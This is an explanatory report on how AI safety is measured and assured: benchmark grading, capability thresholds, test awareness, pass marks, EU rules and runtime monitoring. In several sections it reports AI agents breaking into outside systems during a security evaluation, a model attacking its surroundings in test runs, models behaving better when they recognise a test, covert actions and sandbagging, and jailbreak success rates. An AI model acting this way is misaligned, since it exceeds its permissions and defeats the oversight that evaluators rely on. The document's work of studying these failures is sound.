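Developers judge the safety of language models against two kinds of threshold. A behaviour threshold requires the model to act well enough, for instance by giving harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. A capability threshold requires the developer to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems. A model that barely passes a behaviour test may act worse in use than it did in the test, and one that barely stays below a capability threshold may be able to do more than the test showed.

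Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should report both a model's dangerous capabilities and how well its safeguards work. They tested four models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry, then turned the questions into dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly. If someone got past the safeguards of both o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 would be the more dangerous. All four models are now old, so these results are useful only as an illustration.

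### How AILuminate grades behaviour

AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark for chatbots, has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025). Half are practice prompts for developers, and the other half form a confidential official test with 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts are plain requests from malicious or vulnerable users, and others add a simple pretext. None represents an expert who adapts to the model's answers.

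A group of language models grades each answer as violating the rules or not. MLCommons fine-tuned some of these graders on answers that three people had each labelled. It keeps the exact models secret, because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. The score S is the percentage of violating answers. For all but the top grade, what counts is the ratio

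S* = S/S_ref,

where S_ref is the score of a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores. The last column of the table shows the resulting cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of resistance to adversarial prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in the draft test |
|---|---|---|
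| Excellent | S of at most 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* of at most 0.5 | 0.1–7.7% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 7.7–23.1% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to 3 | 23.1–46.3% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | Above 46.3% |

These cut-offs imply that the reference system gave violating answers to about 15.4% of prompts. "Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the best small open models, which may not be safe enough for a given use. The cut-offs in a draft Chinese test, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, are far more lenient. For prompts about weapons such as nerve gas, they imply a reference rate of about 60%. In that category, a system with 29% violating answers would earn "Very Good", and one with 100% would earn "Fair". An assessor should look up the percentage behind a grade and compare it with the rate acceptable for the intended use.

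Grading errors add uncertainty. MLCommons designed the graders to miss as few violations as possible, so they often flag harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that comparing each system with the reference substantially reduces the effect of this bias on grades, because the reference's score has the same bias. But the bias also pushes the ratio towards 1. Let v be the true share of violating answers, a the share of harmless answers that the graders flag, and b the share of violations they miss. Then

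S = v(1 − b) + (1 − v)a.

Suppose an evaluator wrongly flags 5% of safe responses (a) and misses 10% of unsafe ones (b). A reference system that gives unsafe responses 2% of the time would then have a measured rate of 6.7%. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would measure 5.4%, and one with a true rate of 4% would measure 8.4%. Based on their true rates, which are 0.25 and 2 times the reference system's, these two systems would earn "Very Good" and "Fair". Their measured rates are 0.81 and 1.25 times the reference system's, so both get "Good". No system could earn "Excellent", because even one that never gave an unsafe response would have a measured rate of 5%.

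MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems, mostly from 2024, on their English responses. Four were "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Alongside its French results, MLCommons warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal problems but cannot establish that a system is safe.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

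Most other safety benchmarks are also limited to hazards that their designers already knew about. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) classified 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) test only predefined, known risks. Another 33 search for new examples of partly understood risks. Five deal with problems already documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as distribution shift, and two look for unanticipated risks. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out.

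For 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a share of passes and failures. Such a result counts an insult and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those justify their scale by earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Yu and colleagues also object to treating a failure rate on a benchmark as the probability of harm in use, because some kinds of request are much more common than others. They suggest a correction:

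estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category.

The table applies it to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

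The paper itself gives about 1,150 risky answers for violence and 120 for sexual content. Swapping the two categories' shares of real requests produces these figures, so either the shares or the results are probably in the wrong order. Either way, the two categories have similar refusal rates but very different numbers of risky answers. The correction assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, and it still doesn't account for severity.

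McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed BenchRisk, a method for rating benchmarks, in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They read the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 countermeasures. Each problem has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. Its risk is the product of the two, and a benchmark earns points for reducing that risk. For example, unlimited test runs have a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts runs, which the researchers estimate makes the problem 70% less likely. This lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns about 0.56 points, while WinoGrande, an older reasoning test, earns none.

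All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of five areas: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. But the scores depend on expert judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. Six of the eleven researchers had also worked on AILuminate, which is a reason for some caution about its score. The list of problems is probably more useful to an assessor than the scores.

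Automatic grading can also make an incompetent model look safe. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small models of up to 4 billion parameters. On most of the tests, a safe answer scored 1, a harmful one 0, and an ambiguous or irrelevant one 0.5. Ambiguous answers dominated, and the ranking of models changed significantly with how the researchers counted them.

Suppose model A gives 30% safe, 10% harmful and 60% ambiguous answers, while model B gives 55%, 35% and 10%. If ambiguous answers count as half safe, both models score 60%. If they count as safe, A scores 90% and B 65%. If they count as harmful, A scores 30% and B 55%. An assessor should therefore ask for all three shares, especially for a heavily compressed model, which may produce fewer harmful answers only because it produces fewer coherent ones.

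### Choosing a model for hazards outside the test

A buyer who picks the model with the best safety score may find it less safe than expected when the requests change. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured this effect in *False Floors* while studying safety routers, programs that read each request and decide which of several models should answer it. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model in the pool. In one major benchmark, they identify that model from the test results, which a buyer cannot do in advance.

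Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They held out some categories, chose the model with the fewest harmful answers on the others, and checked how it did on the held-out ones. They trained and tested a router the same way. The table shows the rate of harmful answers on held-out categories.

| Models in the pool | Best model, chosen with hindsight | Best model, chosen on other categories | Router |
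|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

When all 44 models were available, at least one gave no harmful answers in each held-out set, but the models a buyer would have chosen in advance gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time. With new categories of request, the chosen models' rate of harmful answers was 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points higher than the best available models' rate. The gap was only 0.3 to 3.0 points when the researchers split the requests at random, so that the same categories appeared on both sides. Testing with a random split would therefore have missed most of the gap.

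The router does worse than the single model that hindsight shows to be best, but slightly better than the one a buyer would have chosen in advance, which is the fair comparison. In 82–91% of cases, though, it sent every held-out request to the model the buyer would have chosen. The loss from choosing in advance also varies between datasets. Of seven datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina selected by rules fixed beforehand, only three met their main statistical criterion. The safest of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Assessors comparing models should hold out whole categories of hazard and count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

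### How use differs from the test

A system may be tested in one language and used in another. On AILuminate, Gemma 2 9b was graded "Very Good" in English and "Good" in French, while Mistral Large with output moderation was graded "Good" in English and "Very Good" in French. The cut-offs in the Chinese draft suggest that each language has its own reference system. If so, we can't tell from these grades whether either system gave more violating answers in French. Translated prompts may also miss local forms of harm. Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons asked the Indian organisation Tattle to write 2,000 Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crimes because its main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture.

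AILuminate also tests only a single prompt and answer, whereas real conversations can be long. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) describes a test of 15 proprietary models by Cisco, which sells AI security products. Attacks succeeded 2.2–64.9% of the time with a single prompt and 7.9–88.3% over several turns, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. These figures come from deliberate attacks, so they do not estimate harm in ordinary conversations.

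Attacks that use only a single prompt can lower a system's safety grade. In MLCommons' draft adversarial test, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade than they did on ordinary hazardous prompts, and six dropped two grades. MLCommons considers the graders' error rates in this draft still too high for high-stakes decisions.

A model with access to tools can do harm through its actions as well as its answers. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

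### Models that recognise a test

A result like Astra's is less reassuring if the model recognised the situation as a test and would have acted differently otherwise. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83 at telling test from real use (guessing would give 0.5), and people reached 0.92. Both did better with tasks that involved tools than with chats.

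This experiment measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether recognition changes their behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues examined the second question in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Training OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from a user, reduced their rate from 13% to 0.4%. But models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test, so greater awareness may explain part of the improvement.

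An assessor can estimate how much recognition might hide. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves in a share b of other cases, and recognises a share r of the test cases. Then

observed rate = (1 − r) × b, so b = observed rate/(1 − r).

If a model recognises 80% of the test cases and never fails on those, an observed failure rate of 1% could mean a rate of 5% in real use. If it recognises nearly all of them, a perfect score is almost no evidence about real use. If it behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, the observed rate needs no correction. To find out which is closer to the truth, the assessor can compare behaviour on recognised and unrecognised cases and add cases from real use. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so counting mentions will usually underestimate the share of cases it recognises.

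### Capability thresholds and ability the test missed

For a capability threshold, the developer has to estimate the most that a model could do in skilled hands. Let m be the measured ability, g the ability that the test failed to draw out, and T the threshold. The model is below the threshold only if

m + g < T.

A model's score must be below the safety threshold by more than the test could plausibly underestimate the model's ability. Suppose that the threshold is solving 50% of a set of tasks, and the model solves 35%. If better tools and instructions raised an earlier model's score by 20 points, a 15-point margin is not enough. Short time limits, refusals and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, also make the test underestimate ability.

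A capability test should include repeated attempts, even though they inflate an ordinary score, because an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success. A model that solves a task in 5% of independent attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten. The developer should therefore allow as many attempts as a realistic attacker could make.

### How developers act near a threshold

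OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for abilities that could cause severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and management decides.

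In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. These definitions contain no score, so a test result has no exact distance from the threshold.

OpenAI takes precautions before it is certain that a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests and expert judgement, it could not "rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was also rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging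 Face* (2026).

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model can do, and OpenAI was also concerned that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

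Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, its release depends on whether its safeguards meet a behaviour threshold. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring and restricts access to the most advanced abilities. It expects these measures to interrupt some legitimate work at first.

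Anthropic took a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind instead sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level. An alert threshold makes the safety margin explicit, but someone has to decide how large that margin should be. Anthropic's approach avoids choosing a number, but it depends on a developer's willingness to admit doubt about a product it wants to release.

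Critics object to how OpenAI defines its levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require from its safeguards against misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the earlier Low and Medium levels were useful because they showed outsiders how close a model was to danger. Events in 2026 support having more levels. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February and designated Astra as Critical about seven months later, in September.

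OpenAI has continued to release Critical models with restrictions. On 5 November 2026, it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI argues that defenders should be able to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Two weeks later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage of development and the use of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases, and it was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

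Outsiders can rarely repeat capability tests, so an assessor should ask the developer for the model's best score with safeguards switched off, and for the tools, time and number of attempts used to get it. The assessor should also ask how much the score rose when the developer last improved the tools or instructions. If that rise is larger than the gap between the best score and the threshold, the developer has not shown that the model is below the threshold.

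## Setting the pass mark and rechecking it after release

An assessor can set the pass mark by working backwards from the score users need. The pass mark is usually well above that score, because it has to allow for the expected change in conditions and for uncertainty in the test. A high pass mark is not enough by itself, since developers can tune a system to it and conditions can change again after release.

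### A worked example

Suppose that users need 90% accuracy under a known shift, and that the assessor can test the system only on 2,000 ordinary items. The illustrative line from the previous discussion of shifted scores implies a true ordinary accuracy of 95.4%. The pass mark also needs an allowance for sampling error. The standard error is

√(0.954 × 0.046/2,000) = 0.47 percentage points,

so a one-sided 95% allowance is 1.645 × 0.47 = 0.77 points. The pass mark becomes 96.2%, or 1,924 right answers.

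This still assumes that every model falls exactly on the line. If models typically differ from it by 0.1 on the probit scale, the assessor should allow for that too. The sampling error is about 0.05 on the same scale, and the two uncertainties combine to √(0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.11. The pass mark is then

Φ(1.68 + 1.645 × 0.11) = 96.9%.

| What the pass mark allows for | Pass mark | Errors allowed in 2,000 items |
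|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the requirement | 90% | 200 |
| The expected shift | 95.4% | 92 |
| The shift and sampling error | 96.2% | 76 |
| The shift, sampling error and differences between models | 96.9% | 62 |

Because of these allowances, some good systems fail. With a pass mark of 96.2%, a system with a true accuracy of 96% fails about two times in three, even though it exceeds the required 95.4%. A system with a true accuracy of 97% passes 98% of the time. With 20,000 items, the sampling allowance would shrink from 0.77 points to 0.24.

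If the assessor can collect 2,000 labelled items from the shifted conditions, no conversion is necessary. The system then needs to score about 91% on those items, which is the required 90% plus a sampling allowance of 1.1 points.

### Guard bands

Laboratories face a similar problem when they check a sample against a legal limit. If the limit for mercury in waste water is 10 nanograms per litre and a laboratory's measurements have a standard uncertainty of 0.5, a cautious laboratory accepts only samples that measure 9 or less. JCGM (2012), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, calls the interval between this stricter limit and the legal one a guard band.

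If the laboratory accepted every reading up to 10, it would have about a 50% chance of being wrong about a sample that measured almost exactly 10. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties, the chance that an accepted sample is over the limit is at most 2.3%, assuming normally distributed errors. However, the laboratory also rejects more samples that are within the limit. In the worked example, the 0.77 points added for sampling error are a guard band of 1.645 standard errors.

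JCGM also points out that wrong decisions are more common when producers make many items close to the limit. This particularly matters for AI systems, because developers who minimise cost tend to submit systems that only just pass. Suppose 80 of 100 submitted systems have a true accuracy just below 95.4% and the other 20 have 97%. With a pass mark of 96.2%, about four of the 80 and nearly all of the 20 pass. About one in six accepted systems is therefore inadequate, even though each inadequate system had only a 5% chance of passing.

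A guard band can also protect the person under test. In JCGM's example, police use a radar with an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only at a reading of 107 km/h or more. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to withdraw a system people already depend on.

### How much reserve the harm justifies

The right reserve depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. Let A be the harm from accepting a system that falls short, R the harm from rejecting one that is good enough, and p the probability that this system falls short. Accepting it has an expected harm of p × A, and rejecting it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × R. The assessor should therefore accept it if

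p < R/(R + A).

The table applies this rule to the worked example and includes both sampling error and differences between models. It assumes the assessor knows little about the system beyond its score.

| Harm of a wrong acceptance compared with a wrong rejection | Highest acceptable p | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 95.4% |
| 19 times as large | 5% | 96.9% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 97.4% |
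| 999 times as large | 0.1% | 97.9% |

Severe harm may also justify requiring more than 90% under the shift. That decision is about how many errors users can accept and is separate from the reserve, which covers the risk that the system misses the requirement.

When errors are minor and easy to reverse, barely passing can be enough. If a program puts a holiday photograph in the wrong album, the owner can move it in a few seconds. Even if accuracy falls a point or two below the pass mark, a few more misplaced photographs do little harm. Raising accuracy from 95.4% to 96.9% would mean removing a third of the remaining errors, which might require a larger and slower model. The developer could reasonably release the system and fix problems as users report them.

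This argument holds only if users notice the errors. It is weaker if the errors mostly affect one group, or if millions of small errors add up to a large loss.

A bare pass may also be acceptable when errors are serious but the alternative is worse. If a clinic has no radiologist, rejecting imperfect tuberculosis software may mean nobody reads the X-rays. R is then large as well. The assessor should compare the system with whatever people would use in its place.

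### Why a higher pass mark may not be enough

The passing system that costs least to build scores exactly at the pass mark, wherever the mark is set. Raising the mark from 90% to 96.2% helps if developers respond with more training data or a better network, since these usually raise scores under both ordinary and changed conditions. But a developer may instead try more versions until one passes, tune the system to patterns that occur only in the test, or train a much better model and compress it until it barely reaches the new mark. These methods may do little to improve the system's score when conditions change.

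Assessors can make this harder by varying the test. They might publish 12 possible conditions and test each system under three, chosen at random. If a system is weak under one of the 12, the test has a 25% chance of including it. If it is weak under four, the chance of including at least one is about 75%. Publishing the full list is fairer than keeping it secret, because developers can prepare for every condition. However, two systems tested under different conditions are hard to compare, and a developer who learns only that a system failed may not know what to fix. Testing every system under a shared set of conditions plus a few random ones reduces both problems.

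Setting a separate minimum for each condition prevents good results in daylight from hiding failures at night, but it requires much more data. Suppose a system is truly 93% accurate under each of 12 conditions, and the assessor wants its lower confidence bound to reach 90% in every one. To give the system a 95% chance of passing all 12, the assessor needs about 1,500 items per condition, or 18,000 in total, compared with about 930 for a test under a single condition. At an assumed $5 per labelled item, the cost rises from under $5,000 to $90,000.

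Credit for points above the pass mark gives developers a financial reason to exceed it. Suppose the first extra point costs $100,000, the second $200,000 and the third $400,000. If each point brings in $250,000 through higher prices or a better rating, the developer will stop after two. The credit should depend on scores under changed conditions, because extra points on a familiar test may come from tuning to that test. It also has to be large enough to influence developers, and Euro NCAP's credit for robustness layers may not be.

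The assessor can also limit compression after testing. The simplest rule requires the developer to deploy the exact file that passed and to submit any smaller version for a new comparison. This adds little work if the developer seldom changes the system. A complete ban on compression would be harder to justify, because moderate quantisation often does little harm and can save most of the memory.

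All of these remedies can encourage a developer to make the system decline more questions. Suppose a system answers 94 of 100 questions correctly. If it declines ten questions, three of which it would have got wrong, it answers 87 of the other 90 correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 96.7%, which passes a mark of 96.2%, but users get seven fewer right answers. The acceptance rule should therefore also limit how often the system may decline.

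A buyer judging one system should usually set separate minimum scores for the conditions that matter most, since comparability with other systems is less important. An organisation that rates many products has more reason to combine a shared test with randomly chosen conditions. Either can require a retest after a system is compressed.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The article suggests backup or fail-safe plans for this. It specifies neither a percentage nor the size of a safety margin.

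Technical standards are supposed to make these duties more specific. If a provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on both accuracy and robustness. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have key standards ready by the end of 2026.

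Progress on harmonised standards has been slow. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists one as published and the rest as still in development. The published standard covers quality management, and following it creates a presumption of compliance only with Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). Portail Qualité's overview *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026) lists three draft parts of a "trustworthiness framework", on logging, transparency and human oversight, but no general part on accuracy or robustness.

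Both parts now exist as projects. DIN, the German standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of its robustness project in *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft on accuracy is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to contain a pass mark for a particular use, and assessors will probably still have to set their own.

The duties for high-risk systems will apply on fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready:

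- **2 December 2027** for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on another extension. It also describes an exception for systems already on the market before the relevant date, which fall under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards (separate rules apply to systems for public authorities). A recruitment program that only just passes its tests could therefore go on sale in November 2027 and stay outside Article 15 for years. A buyer who wants protection in that case should write the pass mark and the retesting rules into the contract.

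The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Under the 2026 amendments, providers no longer have to use a Commission template for their monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Plans may therefore vary considerably, so an assessor should ask to see the plan before accepting a system.

### Monitoring the inputs

One way to monitor a system is to check whether new inputs still resemble the training data. SafeML, a group of methods introduced in 2020, does this by measuring statistical distance. For each feature of the data, such as brightness, it computes a curve showing the share of training values at or below each level. It then does the same for a batch of new inputs and measures the distance between the two curves.

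The Wasserstein distance is one such measure. For a single feature and two samples of equal size, it is the average absolute difference between values in the same position after each sample is sorted. If four training images have brightness levels of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and four new ones have 0.30, 0.42, 0.48 and 0.60, the differences are 0.10, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10, so the distance is 0.10.

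*Keep your Distance* (2022) says that SafeML users can trust the system's decisions if the distance is below a threshold, but that an operator may need to intervene if it is higher. In earlier experiments, accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew, but the user still has to choose the threshold. *Q-SafeML* (2025) describes this choice as a continuing challenge, although researchers have proposed ways to automate it.

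The original SafeML worked only for classifying tabular data. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022) explains that researchers later extended it to images and added a bootstrap test to make the distances more reliable. The program draws many random samples from the training data and counts how often they are at least as far from the full training set as the new input is. If this happens in 3 of 1,000 samples, the p-value is 0.003. A low p-value is evidence that the input differs from the training data, but it doesn't show that the system will get it wrong. With a large enough batch of inputs, even a tiny, harmless difference will produce a low p-value.

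*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on a simulated convoy of automated vehicles. A neural network read traffic signs, and SafeML compared each image with training images of the predicted sign. A Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence, used the result along with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. In one case, the speed and distance were acceptable but SafeML flagged the image. The estimated probability of a critical failure in sign recognition was 54%, compared with 4% without SafeML, and the vehicle switched to a simpler form of cruise control.

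The researchers' table of ten cases shows both the benefit and the problem:

| | SafeML flagged it | SafeML did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign read wrongly | 6 | 0 |
| Sign read correctly | 2 | 2 |

Two of the eight alarms were false. Arshadizadeh and colleagues also acknowledge occasional missed alarms but give no rate. They describe one of the two unflagged signs as misread in the text but list it as correct in the table. The experiment concentrated on misread signs, so these ten cases cannot show how often false or missed alarms would occur in normal driving.

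A single photograph usually has a narrower range of colours than a whole collection, so comparing the two may make ordinary images look unusual. This could explain the false alarms. The paper's rule for raising an alarm is also unclear. The formula flags an image if any of its three colour channels has a p-value of 0.01 or less, but one sentence requires all three to differ. If the channels were independent, the first rule would flag about 3% of ordinary images, and the second would flag one in a million.

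False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose a system reads 10,000 images a day and 10 of them would cause a serious error. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 109 alarms, of which nine are real. Operators who find that most alarms are false may start to ignore them.

### Monitoring safety directly

Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, argue that developers should stop treating every distribution shift as a failure. A system may work well on unfamiliar inputs, as CARE did in most of its transfers between datasets. A system that stops whenever its inputs look unusual may stop needlessly, and a vehicle with no human driver may have no safe way to stop making decisions. Lin and Lee cite medical monitors, whose excessive alarms tire staff and can endanger patients.

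They recommend monitoring the safety requirement itself. Suppose that a vehicle must stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle. The monitor predicts the vehicle's path and calculates

safety value = predicted smallest distance − 2 metres.

If the prediction is 3.1 metres, the value is 1.1. The monitor then puts a range around this value to allow for prediction error, and adjusts the range as new results arrive. A range from 0.4 to 1.8 is safe, but a range from −0.3 to 2.5 includes a possible violation, so the monitor raises an alarm. An unusual road surface would trigger an alarm only if it made a violation more likely.

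Lin and Lee report that in simulated driving their monitor caught most violations in good time, even under shift, and that continued learning reduced false alarms. They also say the monitor needs to become more efficient before it can run in real time. The guarantee for its prediction ranges holds under any shift but, as with other online methods, covers only the long-run average.

They also propose repairing the input. A program chooses a series of changes, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, to make an image more like the original data. In their experiments, this restored part of the accuracy image classifiers had lost. It could be risky for X-rays, because a filter that removes noise might also remove a faint sign of disease. The paper is a short argument for a research programme, and both of its main examples are the authors' own work.

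Direct monitoring is the better choice when the system can measure safety in time to act. A car can measure its distance from an obstacle, but tuberculosis software cannot immediately detect that it has missed a case. When errors are slow to appear or hidden, an input monitor can still signal when to collect labelled cases. However, it can miss a change in the relation between input and answer, because the inputs may look the same. The assessor should therefore also require regular checks on randomly chosen cases, whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm.

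Suppose that a team checks 200 random cases a month for a system that must be right 90% of the time. The team could follow these rules:

- With 188 or more right answers, there is good evidence that the system still meets the requirement.
- With 173 to 187, keep the system running and add next month's cases before deciding.
- With 172 or fewer, switch to the fallback and retest.

The last rule is a guard band in the system's favour. If the true accuracy is 92%, the system scores 172 or below in only about three months in 1,000. If accuracy has dropped to 85%, the system scores that low in about two months out of three, so the team has a 90% chance of noticing the drop within two months. Where two months of excess errors would be unacceptable, the team needs more cases or more frequent checks.

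### Fallback and retesting

A fallback may be a person, a simpler program or an earlier version of the system. The assessor should test it under the same changed conditions as the main system, because they may disrupt both. An earlier version that uses the same camera will not help if the lens is dirty. The fallback also needs enough capacity. If a monitor sends 100 X-rays a day to a radiologist who can read 40, patients will wait or staff will start overriding the alarms.

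The developer and the buyer should agree before release on what will trigger a retest:

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains, prunes or quantises the system | Repeat every test on the old and new versions |
| Someone changes a cut-off, prompt or settings file | Repeat the ordinary test and the shifted tests most likely to be affected |
| The system gets a new camera, site or language | Collect and test a shifted set from the new source |
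| A group becomes more common than the safety margin allows | Measure that group's error rate again on recent cases |
| The input monitor keeps raising alarms | Label a random sample of recent cases and check the score |
| The monthly check falls below its lower limit | Use the fallback while finding the cause |
| A fixed period ends, such as 12 months | Test on fresh items, including any new conditions seen in use |

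For example, if a clinic uses qXR and wants to meet WHO's specificity target, a suitable trigger for rechecking would be when former patients make up 35% of uninfected people.
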